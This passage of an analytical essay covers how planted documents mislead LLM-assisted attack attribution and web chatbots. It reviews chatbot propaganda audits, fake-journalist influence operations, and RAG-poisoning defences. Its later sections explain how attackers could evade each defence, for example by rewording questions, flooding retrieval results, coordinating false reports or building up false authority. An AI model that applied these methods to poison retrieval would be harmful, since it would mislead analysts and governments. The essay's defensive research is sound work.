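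The percentages should not be read as the probability that each group was the sole culprit, because they add up to 330% in the first answer and 340% in the second. Scaled to total 100%, Ember Bear's 85% becomes 25% and Sandworm's 75% becomes 22%. An analyst who saw only the "85%" would think Ember Bear was almost certainly responsible.

This is the only one of the four studies that reports a model naming a different culprit after someone added documents, but it differs from the grid example. The added reports were genuine, and no opposing reports supported the first answer. The study prints only one answer for each condition, so chance could partly explain the change. Both answers also pointed to the same state, since Sandworm and Ember Bear both belong to Russian military intelligence, so a government deciding how to respond to Russia would have got the same basic answer.

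Reports that agree can also seem to conflict because they use different names for the same group. Adamov and Carlsson list about a dozen names that companies and agencies use for Ember Bear, including Cadet Blizzard and UAC-0056. A system that counted names without matching these aliases could divide a true majority's votes among several names, which would help a lone false report. Meng and colleagues found that different names for the same malware rarely changed the attribution, because the reports still shared other evidence. But their finding concerns malware names, and a simple vote on group names would not use any other evidence.

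Meng and colleagues also propose a consistency score that could supply the missing count. They change details of a case that should not affect the answer, such as the date or the victim's industry, and ask the model again. The score is

Ω = (number of altered versions that get the original answer) / (number of altered versions)

For the grid example, each altered version would instead add one planted report, and 1 − Ω would be the share of cases in which the named state changed. Some answers change by chance, so the researchers would also have to repeat the question without adding anything. They would also need to vary how many of the honest reports were independent, because a careful reader would sometimes change the answer too.

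### A leaning towards well-known actors

A model may name the wrong state for a reason unrelated to the planted report. It has learned from its training text which groups people usually blame, so its prior odds may favour those groups before it reads anything about the new attack.

ChatGPT's first answer on WhisperGate looks like an example. Its analysis listed SaintBot, malware with known links to Ember Bear, but left Ember Bear out of its top five. It ranked Sandworm first and included the Lazarus Group, a well-known North Korean group. Ember Bear was much less known, and CrowdStrike had first discussed it publicly only in March 2022.

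But the evidence itself also pointed towards Sandworm. Adamov and Carlsson trained eight conventional statistical programs on the traces of ten groups, and five ranked Sandworm first, while three chose Ember Bear. These programs had no access to news or to information about either group's reputation. A leaning towards Sandworm could still explain why ChatGPT omitted Ember Bear, but the evidence could be enough to explain why it put Sandworm first.

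Meng and colleagues found a similar habit across many more cases. In what they call overfitted reasoning, a model follows a memorised shortcut, such as always assigning a shared tool to the same frequently reported group when the reference answer lists several. This appeared in 2.92% of cases for general-purpose models and 18.14% for security models. A related error, choosing a common pattern when the evidence described a rare one, appeared in 22.71% and 24.05% respectively. Both categories include errors about malware and methods, so neither figure is a rate for culprits alone. The difference in the first category suggests that training a model on threat reports can strengthen its habits as well as its knowledge.

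Training reports can also omit the group behind an attack. In one of the collections that Jin and Shin used, 53.8% of the hacking groups in the test reports never appeared in the training reports. ARBITRA found 47.7% of all the correct entries in that collection, while GPT-5.5, without the special training, found 74.3%. The entries included malware and techniques as well as groups, so unfamiliar groups can explain only part of the gap. Still, a model that has learned a fixed set of groups is likely to do badly when a new one carries out an attack.

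Such a leaning helps a planted report when the report blames the state the model already favours. In the earlier calculation, nine reports blaming State A, with five separate origins, faced one report blaming State B that the reader trusted at 99%. With even prior odds, the result favoured State B by 1.4 to 1. If the model starts out favouring State A by 3 to 1, the result favours State A by about 2.1 to 1. If it starts out favouring State B by 3 to 1, the result favours State B by about 4.3 to 1. The leaning matters most when the majority has few separate origins, since nine independent reports would still favour State A by about 7 to 1 after a 3 to 1 leaning towards State B.

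Someone planting a false report therefore does best to blame a usual suspect, as in Pareschi's misdirection by overcommitment. Attackers have done something similar with malware. The malware used against the 2018 Winter Olympics, which has been attributed to Sandworm, imitated the Lazarus Group's. Jin and Shin cite this attack as a model for their experiments. A report that blamed an obscure group would have to overcome the leaning toward usual suspects, even if it were correct. An honest report that correctly named Ember Bear in January 2022 would have faced this difficulty.

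Experiments with invented people and fictional worlds can't measure this effect, because the model has no prior leaning about them. In the grid case, its training data would contain nothing about the event but may contain a great deal about the suspects. To separate the leaning from the effect of the documents, researchers could first ask the question without the reports, then swap the two states' names in all ten reports. If the model relies on the documents, its answer should change after the swap. If it still names the same state, its leaning determined the attribution. Without the swap, a test in which the nine honest reports always name a usual suspect would make the model look more resistant to planted reports than it is.

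## What deployed chatbots and recorded incidents show

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose or wrote the texts that the model read. A public chatbot searches the live web, which contains honest reporting, propaganda and outdated pages, and only a few of these pages enter its context. Several groups have audited these chatbots by asking about subjects on which state propaganda circulates online. Their headline figures range from 5% to 71%, partly because they counted different things.

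The audits bear on whether chatbots repeat a false source even when good reporting contradicts it, or mainly in a data void, where little does. If this happens mainly in data voids, the nine honest grid reports would protect an analyst once the chatbot could find them. The nine reports might not be enough if chatbots also favour false sources over good reporting, as happened in some laboratory tests.

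### Thirteen questions to four chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. The network is a group of websites that present Russian government stories as independent news. NewsGuard suspected "LLM grooming", in which someone floods the web with false claims so that chatbots pick them up in training or through a search.

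*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, tested that suspicion. On 22 April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions through their public websites. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely matched Pravda stories too obscure for anyone to have debunked. The researchers asked each chatbot the full set four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, collecting 416 answers in total.

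Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to the researchers' own. None appeared in the 96 answers, out of 416, that dealt with the three widely debunked claims, though an even spread would have put about eight there. The researchers conclude that chatbots link to such sites when they find nothing better. Three questions are too few for a firm comparison, but this is the most direct evidence in any of the audits that good reporting keeps chatbots from citing a false source.

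The false answers and the links mostly came from different chatbots. Gemini confirmed the false claim in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, which works out to 14 of the 21 false answers. Copilot supplied almost all the links, so it must have linked to a Pravda site in nearly a third of its 104 answers. Most of the false answers therefore had no Pravda link, so a pattern in the links can't explain them. The researchers could not rule out that the chatbots had made up some of the false answers, but thought it unlikely because several chatbots had confirmed the same false claims.

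Some answers that didn't confirm a claim still made it seem more credible. Of the 30 that linked to a Pravda site without supporting a false claim, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. In the grid case, an answer that described the reports as conflicting would give the planter a smaller success by making the evidence look divided.

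The study provides weaker evidence about motive. Someone can deliberately exploit a void by publishing a false story on a subject nobody else covers, so links in answers to obscure questions could result from either grooming through search or an innocent lack of coverage. The researchers note that people may create some voids artificially.

### Questions that only one side has answered

The Global Disinformation Index, which rates websites for the risk of disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Researchers collected claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover, and turned them into questions for the models. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

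When Claude repeated a false or contested claim, it presented the claim as true 28% of the time and flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time. For Mistral the figures were 48% and 20%. Claude repeated such claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, so Claude stated one as fact in about 20% of its answers (0.70 × 0.28) and Mistral in about 34% (0.71 × 0.48).

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry had announced that it had, but according to GDI it had not. One of Mistral's answers was yes, with the ministry named as the source. Claude's answer attributed the claim to the ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, with no independent confirmation. An analyst with nine reports that share one origin would need a model to detect this kind of circular reporting.

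Over eight attempts, Mistral's replies ranged from treating the capture as settled fact to finding no evidence for it. The most sceptical reply included the point that the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group that tracks the fighting, did not list Volnoye among the places Russia had recently captured. That omission is some evidence against the capture, because the institute would normally record it. But a user who asked only once might have received any of the other replies. If the researchers repeated every question eight times, the 128 answers came from only 16 questions, and a few unusual ones could have shifted the percentages considerably.

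Blocking the suspect sites did not clearly help. When the researchers gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the claim about as often with the list (10 of 34 answers) as without it (13 of 34), though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Claude may have found the same claims on sites that weren't on the list, or been influenced by the question, which already contained the claim.

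### Propaganda among plentiful reporting

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, put about 180 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October and November 2025 for its report *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026). The questions covered some of the most heavily reported conflicts in the world: the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension between China and Taiwan. About a third of the questions were neutral and the rest were slanted, and all ended with an instruction to cite sources. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers.

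That total is much less worrying to a reader who would not put Al Jazeera in the same class as the Pravda network. FDD counts Al Jazeera as state-aligned, largely because Qatar's government funds it and the ruling family runs it, and the chatbots cited it 52% of the time. Pravda sites and TASS, Russia's state news agency, appeared for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. When the researchers asked for the latest casualty figures in that war, Claude cited a Pravda site, although no Pravda site appeared in the first 100 results of an ordinary Google search.

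So a dubious source can reach a chatbot's answer even on a subject with abundant coverage. The researchers did not score whether such sources made the answers false, but they noticed that answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited. When asked which parts of Gaza were under Israeli military control, ChatGPT wrote that it was more than 50% of the territory and linked to pages with figures of 70% and 81% in their headlines. Those figures also included no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, so ChatGPT may have been right to give a lower number.

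FDD attributes the pattern mainly to access. State media are free to read, while many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI systems. The memo cites a study by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles to answer questions. A chatbot can therefore find very little on a subject that has been well covered. In the grid example, the two security companies might sell their analyses to subscribers and the four newspapers might block the chatbot's search tool. The chatbot would then find a few honest reports at most alongside the planted one, even though whoever planted it had done nothing to displace the rest.

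### Why the audits disagree

The three headline figures measure different things.

| Audit | Questions | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13, on false claims that ranged from widely debunked to obscure | Answers that confirmed the false claim | 5% |
| FDD | About 180, on three heavily reported conflicts | Answers that cited state-aligned media | 57% |
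| GDI | Built from claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |

Whether Claude's cautious answer about Volnoye counts as a failure depends on the scoring rule. It would pass under the Harvard study's rule because Claude did not confirm the claim. It would count against Claude in the FDD memo if the answer linked to TASS or Sputnik, and GDI counted it as a repetition in its 70% figure. For an analyst, the answer was close to ideal because Claude reported the claim, traced it to one origin and said that nobody had confirmed it.

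NewsGuard's 33% figure has a similar problem. According to *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. It also used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and did not publish all of them.

Counting only false claims stated as fact narrows the gap, but the rate is still 5% in the Harvard study, against roughly 20% and 34% in GDI's. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference, because GDI selected for voids and the Harvard researchers did not. Five of the Harvard questions also came from a report NewsGuard had published the month before, so a chatbot searching in April could have found NewsGuard's debunking. The Harvard study's four chatbots were also all different from GDI's, and the studies were more than a year apart.

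Reading a chatbot's answers is a better way to tell which sources it used than checking its citations. In GDI's test, Claude sometimes searched without producing any citations, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the wording of its answers. Claude also opened more Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral did, but used fewer of them in its answers. Counting the pages opened would have made Claude look worse than Mistral, although its answers were more careful.

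On balance, the audits suggest that chatbots repeat false claims mainly where good reporting is missing. They don't settle the question, because none tested the same claim before and after reliable coverage appeared. None used a document written to override the honest sources on a particular question, as the laboratory attacks did. A chatbot that resists the Pravda network's mass-produced stories might still follow a report that gives reasons to treat all the others as out of date.

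Voids are also a bigger problem for attribution than the phrase "little coverage" suggests, because questions about an intrusion are often narrow and a planter can create a void even within a well-covered event. If the planter invents a server for the tenth grid report and claims that State B controlled it, nothing in the nine honest reports will contradict the claim. An analyst who asks about that server will find only the planted report, whereas asking who carried out the intrusion should bring up all ten.

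### False journalists and a false think tank

People are already producing documents that could serve this purpose. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, about two groups of accounts it had banned, one originating in Russia and one in Iran.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists from Western countries and offered their articles to real publications. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that almost 100 articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen small to medium-sized outlets that mostly covered international affairs. One of the invented authors, "Ervin B. Hoskins", called himself an American freelance writer, but Instagram's records placed his account in Iran.

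An analyst who found several of these articles in a search would see different names in different publications and might take them for independent sources. This deception is more ambitious than the tenth grid report because it makes a claim appear to have majority support. It also exploits the models' tendency to follow whichever claim appears most often.

The Russian operation ran a Latin American research organisation, the Social Research Center. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026), its operators tricked local people into working there. The staff interviewed regional experts and wrote reports in good faith, apparently without knowing who employed them. Anyone who checked the reports' authors would have found real people doing real research, which could have made a forgery on the same site seem credible.

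OpenAI had exposed a cruder Russian front in August, the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI sampled were copies of real academics' work. A search for duplicated text could have exposed the institute, but would have been much less useful against a front whose staff wrote most of its material.

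The Latin American operation also produced forgeries, including emails and audio recordings. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI* (2026), a Bulgarian article that relays NBC News, describes a recording from the May protests in Bolivia in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial. OpenAI placed the operation in the second-highest of six categories for how far such campaigns spread, the first time it had given a rating that high.

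These effects were on politicians, journalists and the public. They show that someone will pay for false institutions and bylines and that real outlets will publish the results, but they don't show that a chatbot relied on any of this material. AI was also only part of the work. According to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* (2026), OpenAI believes the groups' methods largely resembled those used before generative AI.

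The operators' internal reports could also mislead anyone trying to attribute events. The operators used ChatGPT to write these reports on their own achievements, and OpenAI could not confirm everything in them. CNA reports that the operators even asked the models to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. An investigator who obtained only these reports would have had genuine documents in which the operators claimed responsibility for things they had not done. A model summarising the reports would have had little evidence that these confessions were false.

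OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia but did not name an agency. It reported that the operators asked about Politology, which many regard as a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. This is a lead, but it doesn't prove that they worked for Politology, since people may ask about a rival or a possible client as often as about their employer.

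### The Chinese ship

No publicly known case combines all the elements of the grid example: a planted document, a model that followed it, and a state wrongly blamed for an attack. The closest recent incident involved a model and a false conclusion that almost led to military action.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

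Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false".

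The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen invites some doubt, but in the usual format the same text looked like the work of the intelligence system. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* (2026) reports that officials treated it as regular intelligence. The chatbot's error had become a separate report, like the eleventh document in the grid example. Mixing sources could have had a similar effect, because a weak claim from the open web can seem as reliable as the secret material beside it.

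The cause of the original error is unknown. The chatbot may have misread an accurate manifest, relied on a false web page, or connected two true but unrelated facts. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that anyone planted a document. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Without seeing the chatbot's inputs, outsiders can't tell whether better sources would have prevented the mistake.

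The public evidence also comes from a single CNN investigation, which newspapers around the world repeated. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to its questions. Two of the sources described the armed boarding party. The four may have had separate knowledge of events, but readers cannot check how independent they were.

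The case shows that an AI-assisted error can pass through a military reporting system and start an operation before anyone checks where the error came from. One case can't show how often this happens. The public learned of this error because officials caught it in time and someone later talked to reporters.

### The missile in Poland

Single-source errors of this kind also happen without a language model. On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine, a missile hit the Polish village of Przewodów, near the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. The Associated Press (AP) reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, which would have meant that Russia had killed people in a NATO country. Its only source for the claim was an unnamed senior US intelligence official.

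The next day, Poland's president and NATO's secretary general said the missile was probably Ukrainian, fired in defence against the Russian attack. The AP withdrew its story and published a correction. Semafor later obtained internal AP messages in which one editor wrote that they could not imagine a US intelligence official being wrong about such a thing.

The editor relied on the source's standing, much as the models in Schuster and colleagues' tests favoured a government's version of a fact. The claim also fitted what people already expected on a day of heavy Russian strikes. No public evidence suggests that the official meant to deceive anyone. An early assessment may have been wrong, so the story is a case of honest error and thin sourcing and can't show how a planted document would have fared.

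The incident does show how quickly one source can look like a majority. The AP supplies news to outlets around the world, so its claim soon appeared under many other outlets' names. If chatbots with web search had been in common use that evening, they would probably have found many articles blaming Russia and hardly any naming a Ukrainian missile, and the first accurate report would have looked like an outlier.

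## Automatic defences and how they performed

A defence against planted documents has to discount a false report without discarding an accurate one that disagrees with the rest, as the first report of a Ukrainian missile in Przewodów would have done. Checking the text for signs of forgery has had little success. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that defences that try to identify and remove planted documents had almost no effect on most attacks. Threat reports are especially hard to check this way because their content is often new and their style is easy to copy.

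Other defences compare documents or publishers. Some look for the answer that most documents support, some score each source, and some test each source against claims in the others.

### Answering from each document separately

In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the retrieved documents together, so a planted one can change how it treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called RobustRAG that prevents this. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. If each group holds one passage, a planted passage can corrupt only one of the answers being combined.

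Combining the answers is difficult because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. RobustRAG does it in two ways. In the first, a program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. In the grid example, "State A" would appear in nine answers and "State B" in one, so only "State A" would remain. In the second, the system combines the groups' predictions each time the model chooses the next word. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far one group can sway the choice.

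Separating the documents would weaken a planted report that claims the other nine rely on a withdrawn finding, because the model would never read that claim alongside them. An honest correction would lose its effect for the same reason.

RobustRAG also provides a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about the worst an attacker could do. For a question with a known correct answer a, the certificate is a number τ such that

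M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that an attacker could cause by planting up to k′ passages

M measures the quality of a response. If an answer can only be right or wrong, τ is 1 or 0, and certified accuracy is the share of questions where τ is 1. The guarantee covers passages with any wording, at any rank, from an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, whereas an ordinary test can only show that the attacks someone tried failed.

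Xiang and colleagues mainly studied one planted passage among ten, the same proportion as in the grid example. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly but had no certified accuracy. In tests with real attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

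The certificate can only help if passages with the right answer outnumber the planted ones. The honest passages don't have to be independent, but nine reports misled by the same false flag wouldn't meet this condition because they would all be wrong. Researchers also need the correct answer to calculate τ, so the 38% applies to a test set. An analyst asking about a new intrusion could learn, at most, that one planted report was too few to change the result.

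### Keeping the documents that agree

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a majority, but uses it to choose which documents to keep. The model then answers once, from those documents.

An encoder, a separate model that converts text to numbers, first reads the question alone and then the question with each document. Subtracting the first result from each of the others shows how document i shifted the encoder's numbers:

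δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

The system ignores numbers that barely change, caps unusually large shifts, and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic. The remainder, zᵢ, should reflect what the document asserts. The system then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the zᵢ, which a few outliers can't move far. It scores each document by its distance from that point and from its nearest neighbours, discards the most distant, and passes on at most half of the original documents. With ten reports, the model would answer from no more than five, even if none were planted.

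Quan and colleagues tested this on three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three sets of 100 questions. The table shows averages across the nine combinations of model and question set. The attack is PoisonedRAG with one planted document among ten. TrustRAG is an earlier defence that also uses what the model learned in training.

| Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, one planted document | Attack success rate |
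|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 50% | 43% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 73% | 16% |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% |

RAGSentinel had by far the lowest attack success rate, but under attack its answers were correct no more often than RobustRAG's. It seems to have replaced some of the attacker's answers with other wrong answers, or with no answer. TrustRAG was the most accurate of the three, but it draws on what the model learned in training, which would not help with an intrusion that happened last week.

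All three defences lowered accuracy when nobody was attacking. RobustRAG lost the most on HotpotQA, where its average fell from 73% to 56%. Those questions require facts from two articles, and a model that reads each passage alone can't combine them. Attribution often requires combining facts too, for instance when one report describes the malware and another identifies who rented the server. RobustRAG also took about three seconds per question, compared with one second for RAGSentinel and half a second without a defence.

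RAGSentinel's certificate covers the documents that it passes to the model and says nothing about the model's answer. If its conditions hold, none of those documents is planted. Planted documents must make up less than half of the set, the honest ones must lie close together in the encoder's numbers, and the planted ones must lie far from them. One of the conditions is

‖μ‖ > k / (k − 2k′) × Δ

where k is the number of retrieved documents, k′ the number planted, μ the average zᵢ of the honest documents, and Δ the largest distance between any two of them. For one planted document among ten, the multiplier is 10/8, or 1.25. All ten zᵢ add up to zero, because the system has subtracted their average, so the planted document lies 10 × ‖μ‖ from the honest average. It must therefore be more than 12.5 times as far from that average as any two honest documents are from each other.

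Nine rewrites of one government statement might lie that close together, but nine separate investigations written for different readers are unlikely to. The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain when the majority provides the weakest evidence. An analyst also cannot check the condition without already knowing which reports are honest. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption will not hold for every false document.

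*TRIS* describes another filter, which has no certificate. It applies up to three checks:

1. It sorts the retrieved documents into three clusters with a different embedding model from the search engine's, and keeps the largest cluster.
2. It discards documents whose opening words repeat the question almost exactly, a common way to make a planted document rank high.
3. It has a language model answer from memory, and discards documents that contradict that answer without evidence of a genuine update.

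With five planted documents per question and 50 retrieved, the first two checks cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy under attack was 2, 16 and 6 percentage points lower, respectively, than that of an undefended system with no attack. Most of the protection on Natural Questions came from the second check, which an attacker can avoid by rewording the question. Rewording raised the success rate on that dataset to 32%. Adding the third check lowered it to 15% but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question.

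The third check would do nothing in the grid example. The researchers tried it on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it abstained on all ten, so it removed no honest documents. The experiments also barely test the defence against a single planted report, because the attack never succeeded with only one planted document per question, even without the defence. With five planted documents and only five retrieved, the attack succeeded 85 to 93% of the time despite the defence. The researchers blame unreliable clustering, but the planted documents could also have filled all five retrieval places.

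Circular reporting defeats all of these methods. If nine reports repeat one mistaken statement, RobustRAG counts nine votes for it, and RAGSentinel finds a tight cluster around it. Deleting duplicates first would miss a newspaper article that rewords the statement. Someone planting documents can also create the majority by filling several places in the search results. With five planted documents among ten, RAGSentinel's accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%.

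A vote of this kind rejects a true report that no other source supports. It would have rejected CERT Polska's finding on the Polish energy attack, however good the evidence, if many articles were based on ESET's analysis. The system would also have removed the finding before the model wrote its answer, so the reader would not have known that anyone disagreed.

### Scoring the source

A lone report can survive if the system gives more weight to a source with a good record. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) argued for adding such weights to RAG, because ranking documents only by similarity ignores how reliable their sources are. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) developed a score for threat intelligence.

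Their score adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links that point to them. Threat reports rarely link to one another, so AuthRank infers the links. A language model compares pairs of similar documents and rates from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the earlier one. The system treats that rating as the strength of a citation from the later document to the earlier one. The authority of document i among n documents is then

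α(i) = (1 − β) / n + β × Σ [share of j's citation strength that goes to i] × α(j)

The sum covers every document j that cites i, and β is 0.85. Suppose eight of the nine honest grid reports each cite only the ninth, which came first. A report that nobody cites, such as the planted one, has an authority of 0.15 / 10 = 0.015. The first report has 0.015 + 0.85 × 8 × 0.015 ≈ 0.117, nearly eight times as much. These figures are the same whether the eight later reports confirmed the first or copied it.

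Once a document passes a set age, the system lowers its authority, by one percentage point a month in the tests. It then adds the average authority of the author's earlier documents, so that a new report from an established author doesn't start at zero. Finally, it rescales the total to run from 0 to 1.

When a question arrives, the system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest authority scores. It also shows the model each document's score and instructs the model to take it into account. An agent would consult the scores at every step, when choosing what to read and when two sources conflict.

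AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases on MS-MARCO questions with one to five planted documents each. This dataset has no authors or dates, so the test covered only the citation part of the score.

Jia and colleagues also built a collection of about 300 excerpts from security companies' reports, news and Wikipedia, and tried five questions about hacking groups. For each question they added ten planted passages that all gave the same false answer. One question asked which country was behind Cozy Bear, a Russian group, and the planted passages named China. The model answered Russia, although the search returned only one genuine article. That article, from Wikipedia, had an authority score of 0.92, while the highest-scoring planted passage had 0.31.

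That answer named the correct state even though only one source was genuine and the rest were planted, so a majority vote would have got it wrong. It is weak evidence for AuthRank, though, because a model would probably have learned in training that Cozy Bear is Russian, and Jia and colleagues give no result for the same question without the scores. Three of the other four answers were also correct. For the last question, the search returned only planted passages, all with low authority, and the model declined to answer.

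A second test used a single planted document in a data void. The attacker planned to use a web domain to spread malware later, and planted a blog post from an invented company calling the domain harmless. Without AuthRank, the model relied on the post, which had an authority of 0.05, and called the domain benign. With AuthRank, a genuine but less relevant document ranked first, with an authority of 0.21. The model then answered that it didn't know, which was correct because no reliable source had written about the domain.

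*LRCTI* (2025) proposes checking the claim itself. The system searches a collection of threat intelligence for evidence, refining the search as it reasons, and then a language model judges the claim and explains the verdict. It can catch a false statement about a known group, but it may find nothing to compare the claim with when the domain or intrusion is new.

AuthRank is most vulnerable to a planter who imitates or takes over a trusted source. Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker would not tamper with the scores, and listed forged bylines and deliberately built-up reputations as problems for later work. A report planted under a ministry's name would inherit the authority of the ministry's earlier reports. A planter could build authority for an invented journalist by publishing accurate articles under that name for a year before the false one, much as the staff of the Russian-run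 think tank in Latin America did real research. Planters could also exploit the inferred citations. Jia and colleagues noticed that the language model sometimes linked planted documents to genuine ones because the planted ones also contained true information.

Whether AuthRank suppresses a true report that no other report supports depends on who wrote it. An agency like CERT Polska, with many earlier reports in the collection, could keep a fairly high score even when it disagreed with all the other sources, but a small company reporting for the first time would score as low as a forger. Jia and colleagues call this a real drawback, because the first disclosure of an attack is often the most important document about it. They did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses honest new reports.

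### Testing sources against one another's claims

A planted report about the grid would make many claims besides the name of the culprit, and the other reports could confirm or contradict some of them. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, used such claims to score sources. Their system, Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), works in four steps:

1. It divides the sources at random into two groups, has a language model summarise each group, and splits each summary into single claims.
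2. It tests each source on the claims from the other group's summary, so that no source can influence the claims used to judge it. The model records whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or takes no position.
3. It scores each source by comparing its positions with those of the other sources.
4. It drops sources below a threshold, 0.06 in the main tests, and writes a new summary from the rest.

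The score has to reward agreement that comes from knowing the facts. Counting how often two sources agree would not do this, because two sources that contradict everything agree all the time. For source i, another source j and a claim k, the score is

[i and j take the same position on claim k] − [i's position on claim l matches j's position on claim m]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The letters l and m stand for two other claims. The system averages the result over all claims and all other sources.

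If half the claims are true and two careful sources judge all of them correctly, their verdicts always match on the same claim but match only half the time on two different claims, so their average score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two sources that contradict every claim match every time in both comparisons and score 1 − 1 = 0. Jiang and colleagues prove that a source maximises its expected score by finding out the facts and reporting them truthfully, as long as the other sources are informative on average and do not copy one another's errors.

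The test of TTS used 1,100 questions from Natural Questions and 1,299 from ClashEval. Each question had five sources with the right answer, four detailed and one brief, and two with the same wrong answer. One of the two wrong sources also contained a prompt injection. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
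| Summary with an instruction to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| New summary from claims that most sources supported | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The ordinary summary was usually wrong even though correct sources outnumbered wrong ones by five to two. The injection probably explains part of that, so the gain from TTS doesn't show how well it handles false claims without an injection. The third method was also limited to choosing among claims in a first summary that the wrong sources had already influenced.

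The filter could also remove honest sources if they were brief. On Natural Questions, the detailed correct sources scored about 0.11 on average, the deceptive source 0.02 and the source with the injection 0.03. The brief correct source scored only 0.04, below the threshold, because a short text confirms or contradicts few claims. The filter could drop a grid operator's two-sentence first statement for the same reason. Every question in these tests had wrong sources, so the tests didn't measure how much harm the filter does when all the sources are honest. With a small Gemini model, TTS cost about seven cents per question.

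Jiang and colleagues then added four sources that contradicted every claim. A scoring rule based on the majority position gave these four the highest scores, over 0.9, and led to the right answer only 9.5% of the time. TTS scored them close to zero and was right 74.2% of the time. The result shows that TTS doesn't reward conformity for its own sake. However, this was an easy test because the four sources offered no alternative account.

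Sources that coordinate on one false account would do much better. Suppose again that half the claims are true, and that honest and planted reports disagree on every claim. Two reports on the same side then average 0.5 and two on opposite sides −0.5. With nine honest reports and one planted, each honest report scores (8 × 0.5 − 0.5) / 9 ≈ 0.39 and the planted one −0.5. With four honest and six planted, each planted report scores (5 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5) / 9 ≈ 0.06 and each honest one about −0.17. Agreement raises a report's score whether it comes from shared knowledge or from coordination. The Iranian operation's invented journalists show that an attacker can write several consistent false reports.

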